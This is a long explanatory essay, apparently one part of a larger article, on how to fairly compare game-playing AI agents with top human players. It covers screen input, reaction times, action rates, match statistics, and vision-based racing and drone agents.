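Screen input would still leave the agent some visual advantages. *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* (Madan, 2020) describes a game in which AlphaStar could click on objects at the edge of the screen, where only a few of their pixels showed and an expert could not see them. An agent that reads pixels might do the same. The organisers could blur everything outside a small moving circle to imitate human eyesight, but they would have to defend their choice of blur.

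It is easier to measure what the agent does after it moves the camera. Psychologists who study StarCraft II use *looking-doing latency*, the average delay between a player's shift to a new part of the map and the first action there. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* describes it as a robust predictor of skill and reports that it differs between races, so a Protoss agent should be compared with Protoss professionals. Thompson and colleagues took professionals' replays from gaming websites, so the human data would probably not be hard to collect. An agent would fail this test if it regularly acted sooner after a camera move than almost any professional.

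Very short camera views, like Faker's, need a separate check. According to 飯田, Faker takes in only part of each view and works out the situation from what has changed since he last looked. An agent that switched views just as fast but read every health bar each time would get far more information from the camera than he does.

### How should it give orders?

The agent could use a simulated mouse and keyboard, just as the Quake III agents played through a simulated gamepad. Its cursor would have to travel across the screen rather than jump from place to place, and it would have to select units by clicking, dragging a box or recalling a saved group. It would fail if it gave one order to scattered soldiers that it could not have selected together in those ways.

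Its aim also has to be human. People miss more often when they hurry, and they need longer to hit small or distant targets. Fitts's law, a standard result in psychology, describes the second effect. The time needed rises in proportion to

log₂(*D*/*W* + 1),

where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. For a soldier 1 cm wide and 15 cm from the cursor, this comes to 4. For a building 5 cm wide at the same distance, it comes to 2. The organisers could time professionals on targets of each difficulty and record how often they missed. The agent would fail if it was faster than they were at the same difficulty, or just as fast with fewer misses.

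The human figures should come from professionals, because ordinary volunteers would set the limit too low. In tests by Szabo and colleagues, regular League of Legends players hit each target 117 milliseconds faster with the right hand than a comparison group did. Replays record a player's commands but not the cursor's path, so someone would have to make new recordings.

A single average for accuracy can also mislead. In the Quake III games, Jaderberg and colleagues found that their agents hit with 80% of their shots and humans with 48%. But humans were better at long range. They made 17% of their hits from more than five map units away, against 0.5% for the agents, possibly because the agents saw a coarser image. The agents' advantage was in close fights, so a fair test has to compare accuracy at each distance.

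### How fast can people play?

Human reaction times depend heavily on the task. In *At Human Speed* (2018), Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum treat 200 milliseconds as the fastest plausible human reaction in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives 230 milliseconds as the average for professionals at another fighting game, Blade & Soul. People react much more slowly when they have to understand what they see.

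| Task | People | Typical result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click when a colour changes | Regular League of Legends players | 184 ms | Szabo and colleagues |
| Click when a colour changes | Comparison group | About 229 ms | Szabo and colleagues |
| React to something seen | Average person | About 250 ms | Firoiu and colleagues |
| Choose the right response | Regular League of Legends players | 556 ms | Szabo and colleagues |
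| React to an opponent coming into view | Experienced players in Quake III | 559 ms | Jaderberg and colleagues |
| Give commands in battle | StarCraft II professionals | Five-second peaks mostly 200–350 APM | Korzekwa |

The Quake III agents took 258 milliseconds to react to an opponent who came into view. People took more than twice as long on the same task, even though the average person's reaction time is 250 milliseconds. A fair limit on reaction time therefore has to be based on professionals playing the same game, with separate figures for simple and complicated events.

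The spread of reaction times matters as well as the average. The Blade & Soul agent had an average delay of 230 milliseconds, to match the professionals. Suppose an attack lands 260 milliseconds after it becomes visible. An agent that always reacts in 230 milliseconds would block every such attack, while a human who averages 230 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 40 would block about 77% of them.

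The test should measure action rates only during battles, because whole-game figures for actions per minute (APM) mix battles with quiet moments. It should define a battle by a rule such as "units on the screen are taking damage", so that nobody has to judge by eye as Korzekwa did. It should also measure the actions in each second, because AlphaStar's cap of 22 actions in any five seconds would in principle have let it take all 22 in one second.

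The agent would then fail if it acted faster in its fastest battles than the professionals did in theirs. A stricter test would cap it at 215 APM in battle, since Korzekwa found a professional who won without exceeding that. A win under this cap would also satisfy the StarCraft fans who said they would be impressed only by a win at below-human speed. We would learn less from a loss, because most professionals exceed the cap.

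The organisers should count only useful orders and check speed and accuracy at the same moments. An agent could match the professionals' overall speed and miss rate while saving its fastest and most accurate clicks for the same two seconds of a decisive battle, when human aim gets worse.

### Who should it play, and under what rules?

The full rules would include all three races and the maps professionals currently use, with at least one map the agent had never trained on. Restricting both sides equally makes a match more even, but a win then shows less about the full game. In the Blade & Soul matches, both sides had to use the same character class with identical skills, which was fair to the professionals but left 10 of the game's 11 classes untested.

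The opponents should be several of the best current players, each using their usual race, equipment and keyboard shortcuts. Testing against only the world champion is not enough, because one StarCraft strategy can beat a second that beats a third that beats the first. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million such trios among the agents in AlphaStar's league, with each agent beating the next at least 70% of the time. Nearly all of these trios included an agent trained only to exploit others, and only about 200 were among the main agents. An agent might still beat one champion easily and lose badly to the player ranked fifth.

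Professionals study each other's games before a tournament, so they should be able to study the agent's. Canaan and colleagues ask whether a human should also receive a summary of the agent's preferred openings, or even its source code. A large set of replays and a few weeks of unlimited practice games would probably be enough preparation. If an agent wins only before its opponents have prepared this way, it has surprised them and may not be the better player.

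The Quake III researchers tried a short version of this, letting two professional game testers play the same pair of agents for 12 hours while talking freely to each other. By the end, the testers were winning only 25% of games. This suggests that the agents had no easily found weakness, although the testers were not top Quake players and a champion would spend much longer than 12 hours.

Practice is only useful if the agent stays the same, but TLO and MaNa faced changing agents. The developers should choose one agent in advance and publish a digital fingerprint of its files, which would reveal any later change. The agent may still vary its strategies at random, as people do. It could even learn during the match, as long as the copy its opponents practised against learned in the same way.

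Choosing the agent in advance also stops the developers from reporting only their best result. The Blade & Soul team tested three agents with different styles against professionals:

| Style | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11 | 1 |
| Balanced | 5 | 7 |
| Defensive | 5 | 5 |

The three agents together won 62% of their games, but anyone who read only about the aggressive agent would think the figure was 92%. That agent may have been much better than the others. Naming it in advance and then playing a new series would test this.

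### What would happen at a different speed?

An agent that passes all these checks might still depend on being at the fast end of the human range. The best test is to change one of its limits and have it play again.

Firoiu and colleagues tested the effect of delay by putting each action their agent chose into a queue, so that the game received it a fixed number of steps later. They first tried delays of up to a third of a second in six Atari games. Scores fell in five, and the results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed. Delay also made the agents much worse at Super Smash Bros. Melee.

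An earlier agent for the same game reacted in 33 milliseconds, against more than 200 for humans, according to *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Versions with a delay of two or four frames, up to about 67 milliseconds, were still fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at six to ten frames. Ten frames is only 167 milliseconds, so the agent got much worse at delays that were still shorter than human reaction times.

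This doesn't prove that the game needs inhuman reactions. A delayed agent has to choose an action without knowing what the game will look like when the action arrives. People have the same problem, and their brains cope by constantly predicting the near future, which is how a slow human arm can return a fast tennis serve. Firoiu and colleagues gave their agent a network that predicted the state of the game at the moment its action would take effect. They then tested it against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world:

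| Delay | Prediction | Training | Result against Professor Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | No | 7 days | Lost 6–0 |
| 200 ms | Yes | 3 days | Lost 5–3 |
| 233 ms | Yes | 10 days | Lost 5–2 |

The improvement is encouraging, but the samples are tiny. If the two agents with a 200-millisecond delay had been equally good, there would still have been about a 15% chance of the predictive one getting all three wins. Better evidence comes from games between agents, where the one that predicted the whole delay clearly beat the others.

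When the organisers change a limit, they should test the agent both with and without retraining. The size of any drop in results without retraining shows how much this agent relied on the old limit, though part of the drop may only reflect unfamiliarity. The results after retraining show how well the method can do at the new limit. The Quake III team reduced their agents' accuracy to roughly the human level without retraining them. The agents won less often, but still more often than people did, which is good evidence that aim was only part of their advantage.

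For StarCraft II, a professional could play the agent at three different action limits, in random order and without knowing which one applied. If the agent wins 75% of games at every limit, its speed hardly matters. If it wins 90% at the top of the human range and 30% in the middle, most of its advantage is speed. The opponents have to be people, which they were not in DeepMind's test of different action limits. Testers could also slow the whole game down to give the human more time for each decision. A professional who starts winning at half speed was probably losing for lack of time.

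These experiments would need about 150 games at each limit to reliably detect a fall in the win rate from 75% to 60%. Detecting a fall from 75% to 40% would take about 27. Professionals have limited patience, so a realistic test would reliably detect only large effects.

### How many games are enough?

If the result of one game doesn't change the odds in the next, a player who is only as good as the opponent wins the first five games with probability (1/2)⁵, or one time in 32. A 5–0 win is therefore fairly good evidence that the winner is better, but it doesn't show how much better.

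A 95% lower bound answers that question. For a player who wins all *n* games, it is the win rate *p* at which such a sweep would happen only 5% of the time:

*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

After a 5–0 result, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the win rate is about 55%, and after 10–0 it is about 74%. In Elo ratings, a lead of *d* points gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 190 points. StarCraft II's ladder ratings use a wider scale, on which the same win rate corresponds to a lead of about 380.

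If "very clearly better" means winning 75% of games, short matches will often fail to show it. The table shows how many wins an agent would need for 95% confidence that it is the better player by any margin, and how often an agent with a true win rate of 75% would win that many.

| Games | Wins needed | Chance that a 75% agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 9 | 24% |
| 20 | 15 | 62% |
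| 30 | 20 | 89% |
| 40 | 26 | 95% |

Thirty or forty games against each of several opponents is a lot to ask, but in the early 1990s the backgammon program TD-Gammon did play a 40-game series against the former world champion Bill Robertie, losing by one point. The organisers must also fix the number of games beforehand, because the calculation no longer holds if they can stop whenever the agent is ahead.

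AlphaStar used a different agent for each of its ten wins in December 2018. The 74% bound therefore describes only the average agent in the group, and only if TLO and MaNa were equally hard to beat. Each agent won the one game it played, so by the same formula, the lower bound on its win rate is 5%.

### Why are games against humans not independent?

Once people find a fault in an agent that doesn't learn, they can exploit it in every later game, which can make the simple calculation badly wrong. One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. If OpenAI Five's losses had been random, the chance of a given team doing that would have been about one in 10²⁰.

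This can make the result of a short match misleading. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against a professional who hasn't found its weakness, and 20% against one who has. After each game, the professional has a 10% chance of finding it. The agent has a 40% chance of winning all of the first five games. A 5–0 score would suggest a win rate of at least 55%, but the agent's chance of winning falls to 47% by the tenth game and 29% by the twentieth.

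The organisers should publish the results in order and judge the agent mainly on the last games of a long series. A win rate that stays at 75% while the opponents practise and share what they learn is much stronger evidence than a perfect start.

Results against the same opponent also tend to be similar, since a style that suits the agent will suit it every time. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of games per opponent and *ρ* is the correlation between results against the same opponent. If *ρ* is 0.1, a hundred games count as about 34 independent games when played against five professionals and about 71 when played against 20, so it is better to add opponents than games when time is short.

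### Can any match between a human and an AI be fair?

Canaan and colleagues, who argue that no match can be completely fair, list seven ways in which the two sides can differ:

- **Input:** what each side sees.
- **Output:** how each side acts, including its speed and precision.
- **Experience:** how much each has played.
- **Knowledge:** what each has received from others, such as a book of openings.
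- **Compute:** how much computing power each has.
- **Psychology:** whether fear, joy or tiredness affects its play.
- **Common sense:** what each knows about the world outside the game.

Organisers of contests between people usually regulate only input and output, for instance with weight classes or bans on certain drugs. Greater knowledge or calmer nerves count as skill in a person but can look unfair in a machine.

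Trying to remove the caveats leads to strange results. Developers could add random errors to imitate nerves, but that would defeat the purpose of building a good player. They could ban techniques that seem like mere calculation, but everything a computer does is calculation, so no win would ever count. Or they could give the human the same aids. But a chess player given extra boards, tables of openings and finally a chess program would end up copying the program's moves, and the match would no longer be human against AI.

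The argument is convincing, but it is against the idea that winning a game proves human-level intelligence. Forecasts about StarCraft II or League of Legends involve a much weaker claim, mostly that an AI can win without seeing more or acting faster than a person can. *When Are We Done with Games?* proposes a similarly narrow standard. It treats each competitor as a black box and considers only whether its perception and movement are fair, so nerves and computing power don't matter.

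Canaan and colleagues also accept that fairness comes in degrees and that unfair matches are still useful. They observe that after a big result, researchers often build a version that needs less speed or less human help. AlphaStar's second and third versions followed that pattern. Such versions would be easier to compare if developers described their conditions in a common format. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) proposes one.

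Fairness also matters for research, and Choi treats it as a proxy for working on the right problem. Researchers chose StarCraft II because it seemed to require planning and divided attention. An interface that lets the agent win without them removes the reason for choosing the game. Robot soccer's organisers apply a similar principle, which they call preserving the essence of the game. Robots must not run much faster than people, and they may talk to each other only in sounds that humans could hear. A League of Legends match would need a similar communication rule if one AI controlled all five players.

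After months of trying to compare AlphaStar's speed with humans', Korzekwa suggested worrying less about exact comparisons and watching the "broad strokes" of AI progress. On this view, AlphaStar's matches, however unfair, had already shown that either AI could plan ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or a game that seemed to need those abilities can be played very well without them.

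This is good advice for someone who wants a general sense of where AI is going. But the two possibilities have very different implications, and only a more controlled match could show which is true. That general sense also isn't enough to resolve a forecast that names a speed, an opponent and a date.

### Should practice count?

Madan is strict about speed and precision but would not object to AlphaStar's 200 years of practice. Evolution has shaped people's bodies and brains over a very long time, so counting only their hours at the keyboard understates their preparation. Madan also thinks the interesting question is how an agent makes decisions when tested, not how long it trained.

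The second argument is stronger than the first. People inherit good eyesight and quick hands, but no knowledge of StarCraft units like Stalkers or Immortals, and AlphaStar began with human games to copy. The inherited advantage is real, but nobody can say how many years of StarCraft practice it equals.

Limiting practice would also make this a different test, and probably a much harder one, judging by the AI researchers' forecasts for Go. It seems better to let the agent practise without limit, report the total, and test its learning separately. Blizzard regularly changes the maps and the strength of units, and after such a change both sides could have the same 20 hours to adapt before playing. The Quake III researchers did something similar with randomly generated maps that neither the agents nor the humans had seen, and the agents still won more often.

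### Which forecasts would pass this test?

None of the main forecasts includes every condition. Korzekwa's question and Musk's Grok 5 challenge are the strictest about sight and speed, but an agent with perfect aim could satisfy either. The table uses the version of Irpan's prediction with a speed cap. No forecast gave the humans time to study the agent or required the agent to stay the same, so an agent could fulfil any of them by surprising its opponents once.

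| Condition | 2016 survey of AI researchers | Korzekwa's survey, 2019 | Irpan, 2019 | Grok 5 challenge | Polymarket on Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen input only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through a camera | No |
| Mouse and keyboard, or an equal limit | No | No | No | Not stated | No |
| Human reaction time | No | Yes, but undefined | No | Yes, but undefined | No |
| Human action rate in battle | No | Yes, but undefined | Cap of about 700 APM, too high | Yes, but undefined | No |
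| Human pointing error | No | No | No | No | No |
| Full rules | Not stated | Not stated | All races, any maps | Not stated | No |
| Strongest current opponents | Yes | Yes | Any professional | Yes | T1 only |
| Time to study the agent | No | No | No | No | No |
| One fixed agent | No | No | No | No | No |
| Result needed | Win half of games | "Very clearly better" | Win a best-of-five | Beat the best team | Win one match |

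## Has an AI beaten the best humans from images alone?

As of December 2026, there is no public record of an AI beating the best humans at StarCraft II, Dota 2 or League of Legends while playing from screen images. AI has come much closer in racing. In the driving game Gran Turismo, an agent that sees the track only as a small image laps faster than the best of more than 130,000 players, although it also receives exact measurements of its own car's motion. In drone racing, AIs using onboard cameras and motion sensors race about as well as champion pilots.

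Each of these agents was built for one game or one kind of race. Their developers removed one or two kinds of help at a time, so the results give some idea of how much each kind mattered.

| Agent | What it received | Main help that remained | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quake III agents, 2018 | Screen | Faster reactions, better aim at close range | Beat strong players, but no top professionals |
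| OpenAI Five, Dota 2, 2019 | Game data | Game data, direct commands, 17 heroes | Beat the world champions |
| Gran Turismo Sophy, 2022 | Game data | Exact shape of the track ahead | Beat top players |
| First Gran Turismo camera agent, 2024 | Picture and its car's motion | Exact motion data, no human delay | Beat the fastest lap of over 130,000 players |
| Second Gran Turismo camera agent, 2025 | Picture and its car's motion | Exact motion data, no human delay | Never raced a human |
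| Swift drone, 2022 | Cameras and motion sensors | Much faster reactions | Won 15 of 25 races against champions |
| TU Delft drone, 2025 | One camera and motion sensors | Direct control of the motors | Won 3 of 3 races against champions |
| TII Racing drone, 2026 | Cameras and other sensors | Onboard sensors | Lost 5–4 to a human pilot |

### Which games did AIs play from pixels first?

In 2020, DeepMind announced Agent57, which learned to play 57 Atari games from screen images. No human opponent looked for its weaknesses, and DeepMind compared its scores with those of a human tester who scored far below the record in many of the games.

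The Quake III agents did play against people. Jaderberg and colleagues did not let teammates share information outside the game, so the agents had none of the "telepathy" that people noticed in OpenAI Five. In five-minute games on unfamiliar maps, two agents captured an average of 16 more flags than two humans. Humans beat two agents only when partnered with another agent, and then in only 5% of games.

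That is a very large margin, but the humans in the tournament only needed experience with first-person games, and the researchers used a modified version of Quake III. The results are strong evidence that an agent can beat good players from the screen, but they don't show how a champion would have done.

By contrast, Berner and colleagues tested OpenAI Five against the reigning champions, but it received the game's data as numbers. The agents for the fighting games Super Smash Bros. Melee and Blade & Soul had human-like reaction delays, but they also received game data instead of screen images. By the end of 2019, at least one agent had met each of these conditions, but none had met all of them against the best players in the world.

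### What happened when Gran Turismo's AI had to look at the road?

Gran Turismo is a series of realistic driving games for Sony's PlayStation. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent. Sophy set faster lap times than some of the world's top players and beat top players in races with several cars.

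Sophy drove using data from the game instead of images. The game sent it points along the left edge, right edge and centre of the track, covering about the next six seconds of driving, and the position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars. This gave Sophy the exact shape of tight corners, where a human often can't see the end of the bend.

Earlier agents that raced from images fell well short of the best humans, and one from 2021 was about three seconds a lap slower. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that closed that gap.

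Their agent received the driver's view shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, about one five-hundredth of the pixels a human player sees. The researchers switched off the speed display and other on-screen information, and instead gave the agent 17 numbers about its own car, including its speed, acceleration, rotation and recent steering. Ten times a second, the agent chose how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to turn the wheel. Each turn was limited to three degrees so that the agent could not steer faster than a person.

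The agent still had help from game data during training. The training method uses two neural networks, an "actor" that drives the car and a "critic" that predicts how well the rest of the drive will go. These predictions help judge which of the actor's choices were good. Vasco and colleagues gave only the critic the exact shape of the track. The critic is not used after training, so the finished agent drives without that data.

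Korzekwa's question about StarCraft II would probably have allowed the critic to use information beyond the images during training. That information was important, because the agents drove clearly worse when the researchers made the critic work from images as well.

Vasco and colleagues compared the agent with players who had entered online events using the same car and track. They trained five copies for each track and recorded 100 laps from each:

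| Track | Human players | Agent's laps that beat the fastest human lap |
|---|---|---|
| Monza | 138,306 | 94.0% |
| Tokyo | 131,598 | 99.8% |
| Spa | 144,308 | 100% |

The agent beat the best human lap almost every time, which is a demanding standard. The human figure is the single best lap by any of more than 130,000 people, many of whom presumably made lots of attempts. An agent that beat it in only 1% of laps would still take the record after about a hundred laps.

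The agent also did about as well as Sophy, so replacing the track data with a tiny picture barely slowed it. It lost time to Sophy mainly in corners, perhaps because Sophy could prepare for bends before they came into view.

Some of the agent's lead over people came from taking a different route. In one chicane, a quick pair of opposite bends, it drove closer to the edge of the track than the fastest human, slowed down only about a sixth as much, and gained 0.24 seconds. It was slower than the human in some other places. Players who study the agent might be able to copy its better route and beat the current human record.

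### Was the camera agent playing on human terms?

The agent had one large advantage in those tests. Vasco and colleagues had trouble getting pictures out of the game quickly enough, so they paused the game at every step until the agent had chosen an action. Human drivers get no such pause, and at 340 kilometres an hour a car travels about 19 metres in the 200 milliseconds that a fast human reaction takes.

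The researchers then ran the agents at Monza without pauses, and the agents still beat the fastest human in 69.3% of laps. So the pauses helped, but they don't explain the result. Agents that had also trained without pauses beat the fastest human in only 7.45% of laps, or about one in 13.

The agent played in real time and had to cope with the delays of its own hardware, but the researchers did not add a further delay to match a person's reaction time. This may matter less in a time trial than in StarCraft II, because a driver alone on a familiar track knows which corner is coming and can begin to turn in anticipation. Testing the agent with a delay of 200 milliseconds would be a simple way to find out.

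The 17 numbers are a more serious problem for the claim that the agent won "from images alone". The agent could not drive at all without the picture, but it also depended on very precise measurements of its own motion. When Vasco and colleagues added random errors of 2% to those measurements, all the agents they tested could still finish a lap. Only a third could with errors of 4%, and none could with errors above 6%.

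A human player can read the car's speed from the display, but has to use the picture, the sound and the feel of the controls to judge how far the car is sliding. People are unlikely to judge this to within a few per cent. They drive well without doing so, so the agent was using precision that a human doesn't have or need.

The agent was also much less adaptable than a person. Each copy learned one car on one track. When the researchers changed the time of day at Monza, which changed the light and clouds, the agents could no longer complete a lap, though any competent player could have. They also drove poorly in cars more powerful than the one they had trained in. An agent like this would fail a test that included an unfamiliar map.

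So the agent only partly meets the forecasters' usual conditions on game data, though it has beaten the best human times on three tracks. It did this in time trials, where it was the only car on the track and faced no opponents who could learn to exploit its habits.

### Could it race against other cars?

In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) raced the camera agent against 19 cars controlled by the game's built-in drivers. The agent started last and had four laps to reach the front.

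Traffic adds a small version of StarCraft's camera problem, because other cars keep disappearing from view. Lee and colleagues had blacked out the mirror, and to drive safely the agent had to remember that a car it had just passed was probably still beside it. They gave the actor a memory that carried information from one picture to the next. When they removed it, the agent could not overtake a single car.

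With the memory, the agent consistently finished first. On the Tokyo track, it won by a larger margin than a version of Sophy that Lee and colleagues had trained against the same built-in drivers. They think this is because Sophy's data gave each rival car's position and speed but not the direction it was pointing, which the camera agent could see. Knowing that direction helps a driver judge whether a gap on a narrow track is wide enough. Game data is therefore not always better than a picture, since a developer may leave out something any player would notice.

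The claim that the agent is "champion-level" rests on an indirect comparison. Mikail Hizal, who won Gran Turismo world titles in 2019 and 2020, drove the same races against the same built-in opponents. The agent usually won by a larger distance than he did, but the two never raced each other.

Several differences suggest the result would have been closer if they had. The agent had trained against those built-in drivers and could learn their habits in detail. Hizal would block, pretend to attack on one side, and change his approach after losing. He also drove only three races on each track, while the researchers ran 500 for each of the agent's three versions, after choosing the best-performing variant of each. At Le Mans, the agent spent more time in contact with other cars than Hizal did, which could bring penalties in a race between humans.

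Lee and colleagues left races against top humans for future work. Only Sophy, which reads game data, has beaten top players in the same race.

### How did drones catch up with human pilots?

Drone racers also compete using images, through goggles that show live video from the drone's camera. They steer the drone by remote control through a series of gates. AIs have raced champions directly in this sport, using real drones.

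In 2019 AI drones were far behind human pilots. A drone from MAVLab, a group at Delft University of Technology, won $1 million for beating other AI drones, but it then took 11 seconds to complete a course that the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher finished in six (Fortune, 2019).

The first AI to beat champions was Swift, a drone-racing system. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its races against three of them. According to the University of Zurich, the races took place in June 2022 in an airport hangar near Zurich.

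Earlier drones had approached expert speed only with motion capture, a system of cameras around the room that tracks a drone's position almost perfectly. This is comparable to giving a game-playing AI access to the game state. Swift raced without motion capture. One network found the corners of the gates in the camera's picture, and software combined these with a map of the track and readings from a motion sensor to work out where the drone was. A second network then chose how much thrust to use and how fast to turn, which are the same kind of commands human pilots give.

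While preparing Swift, the researchers used motion capture to record its true position during practice flights on the track. They measured how far Swift's own estimates were off and added those errors to the simulator in which it trained. Like the Gran Turismo agents, Swift raced without the extra data.

The human pilots had a week to practise on the track. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, for a total of 15 wins in 25 races. If Swift and the pilots were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 about 21% of the time, so the wins alone are weak evidence that it was the better racer. It would have needed 18 wins to meet the 95% standard.

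Swift's speed is more convincing. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's. Of its ten losses, eight happened because it hit a gate or the other drone, and only two because it was slower than the human pilot.

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift still had advantages over the pilots. It responded to its sensors in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take 220 on average. It also left the starting block 120 milliseconds earlier on average, though that would account for only about a quarter of its half-second lead. Swift could measure its own acceleration, while the pilots stood on the ground and could not feel their drones move. But the pilots had faster cameras, which sent 120 images a second compared with Swift's 30.

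### Who won in Abu Dhabi?

Swift's developers largely controlled the conditions of its races. In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi offered a more independent test. The organisers designed the drone and the track, allowed only one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and banned motion capture at every stage, including practice. The best AI drones then raced the best human pilots in a knockout tournament.

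*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MAVLab team's winning drone beat three former world champions in a row. It reached about 100 kilometres an hour on an indoor track with 11 gates, whose openings were each 1.5 metres wide. TU Delft called this the first time a drone had beaten human pilots in an international drone racing competition.

The heat-by-heat results are less one-sided than "beat three champions" suggests:

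| Round | AI's time | Human opponent's time |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 seconds | Did not finish |
| Semi-final | 16.59 seconds | Did not finish |
| Final | Did not finish | Did not finish |

None of the three champions completed the course against the AI, and the AI didn't complete it in the final either. Three wins in three races would be consistent with a true win rate as low as 37%, by the same 95% standard.

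The AI was faster when neither side crashed. In the tournament's other heats, the humans who finished took between 19.14 and 24.07 seconds. The AI's best time was about two and a half seconds faster than the best of these. The pilots may have crashed because they knew a safe lap would lose.

The team also switched networks during the tournament, using one in the quarter-final and a faster one, retrained from the first, in the semi-final and final. The first network had completed five of its seven recorded flights, and the team's faster networks tended to be less reliable. A slower network completed 88% of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds, so it would have lost to several of the human pilots.

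The drone had less help than Swift in some ways, with only one camera and no motion capture in training. But it controlled its four motors directly, 500 times a second, whereas Swift had sent the same kind of commands as a human pilot. No human could control the motors this way, and it allowed the drone to fly closer to its physical limits.

The drone also relied heavily on its motion sensor. On one practice flight, electrical interference ruined three-quarters of the camera's pictures. The drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture, estimating its position from its own motion, and got through one gate before crashing into the next. A human pilot whose goggles went blank for that long would have very little information to steer by.

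A human won the next championship, in January 2026. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim won a best-of-nine final 5–4 against a drone from TII Racing, a team at an Abu Dhabi research institute. The AI flew faster laps, but it crashed more often and clipped a gate in the deciding heat.

Kim often let the drone take an early lead and concentrated on flying cleanly. This is a good strategy against a fast but unreliable opponent. If an AI wins every heat it finishes but crashes in half of them, a pilot who always finishes will win half the heats, however slow the pilot is, and making the AI faster won't help it.

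An AI that noticed what Kim was doing could have slowed down too. Kaufmann and colleagues had already pointed out that Swift ignored its opponent and flew as fast as it could even when it had a safe lead. They also noted that people can crash and carry on if the drone still works, which Swift had not learned to do. A researcher at TII named the same weakness after the 2026 final, and added that unfamiliar lighting or air disturbed by another drone could make its drone lose control.

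The 2025 and 2026 finals had different AI teams and different pilots, so Kim's win doesn't mean AI racing got worse. A longer series may have suited the human, who had time to find out what worked. On these results, the best AI drones are faster than the best humans over a clean lap and about as likely to win a race.

### Has any team strategy game fallen on human terms?

No AI has beaten the best humans from images alone. OpenAI Five's win over OG, still the best-known AI victory over a champion team, relied on game data and a reduced set of heroes. There is no public record of an agent beating a professional team at Dota 2 or League of Legends from the screen.

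The same is true of StarCraft II, a strategy game played by individuals. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar's 2019 results as the game's milestone. But AlphaStar did not play from the screen, and no agent limited to screen images has a published win over a top professional.

Connecting an AI to the screen, mouse and keyboard is no longer the hard part. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a general-purpose agent that takes in video and returns key presses and mouse movements. *LOLPlay* (2026), a set of tests published in November, uses a similar setup for League of Legends. The agent receives screenshots, with no list of units or their health, and the game keeps running while it decides, so its target may have moved by the time it clicks. But its teammates are computer-controlled, and the tests count it as cooperating when it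 helps them with a kill. This requires much less coordination than playing with four professionals against a team like T1.

Racing also gives some evidence against Irpan's worry that an agent's reliance on game data would be almost impossible to fix. About 28 months after Sony's researchers published Sophy, they published an agent that was just as fast around an empty track without using the track data.

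StarCraft II would be harder in several ways. A racing driver always looks forwards, so the agent never has to decide where to point the camera. It also makes only two choices at a time, steering and pedals, while StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, according to the 2025 review. And a driver finds out within a second or so whether a corner went well, while a StarCraft player may lose because of a building they failed to scout ten minutes earlier.

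The amount of practice differs greatly too. Lee and colleagues trained on 20 PlayStation 4 consoles. Gran Turismo can't run faster than real time, so 20 consoles produce at most 20 years of driving in a year. At that rate, the 45,000 years OpenAI Five spent on Dota would take more than two thousand years. Training an agent to play Dota from the screen would require running and rendering a huge number of games at once, unless the agent could learn from far fewer games.

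The racing agents' training method could reduce part of that difficulty. During training, a StarCraft II critic could receive the full lists of units while the actor received only the screen image, and the actor could start by imitating human replays, as AlphaStar did. But the actor would still have to learn where to look, and even AlphaStar was weaker when it had to move the camera.

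## How well do general-purpose models play from the screen?

Each of the racing agents learned only one game. Companies train general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to write, program and use computers, and these models can attempt almost any game without further training. By late 2026 the best of them needed fewer moves than ordinary people to solve unfamiliar puzzle games, and some had finished long commercial games from screenshots. But those games don't advance until the player acts, and a large model is usually too slow to compete with a decent human in a game that keeps running.

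### What happens between the picture and the click?

To play a game, a model needs a *harness*, which is software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A typical harness sends the model a screenshot and a list of allowed actions. The model reasons about the screenshot in text, then writes an action, such as a click at a particular spot. The harness performs the click and sends the model the next screenshot.

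A model that takes two seconds per reply and gives one action each time would manage 30 actions per minute (APM), while StarCraft II professionals mostly peak at 200 to 350 in battle. The harness can close this gap by letting the model write ten actions per reply, which gives 300 APM.

Writing more actions per reply doesn't make the model react faster, though. On average, an enemy will appear halfway through a reply. The model then needs another second to finish that reply, which is based on an old screenshot, and two more to respond to a new one. Its reaction time therefore averages three seconds and can reach four, compared with just over half a second for the League of Legends players in Szabo's tests. The harness could cut the average to 2.25 seconds by sending a new screenshot every half second without waiting for earlier replies. But the delay could never fall below two seconds, and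 the model would have to make each decision without knowing the results of the last few.

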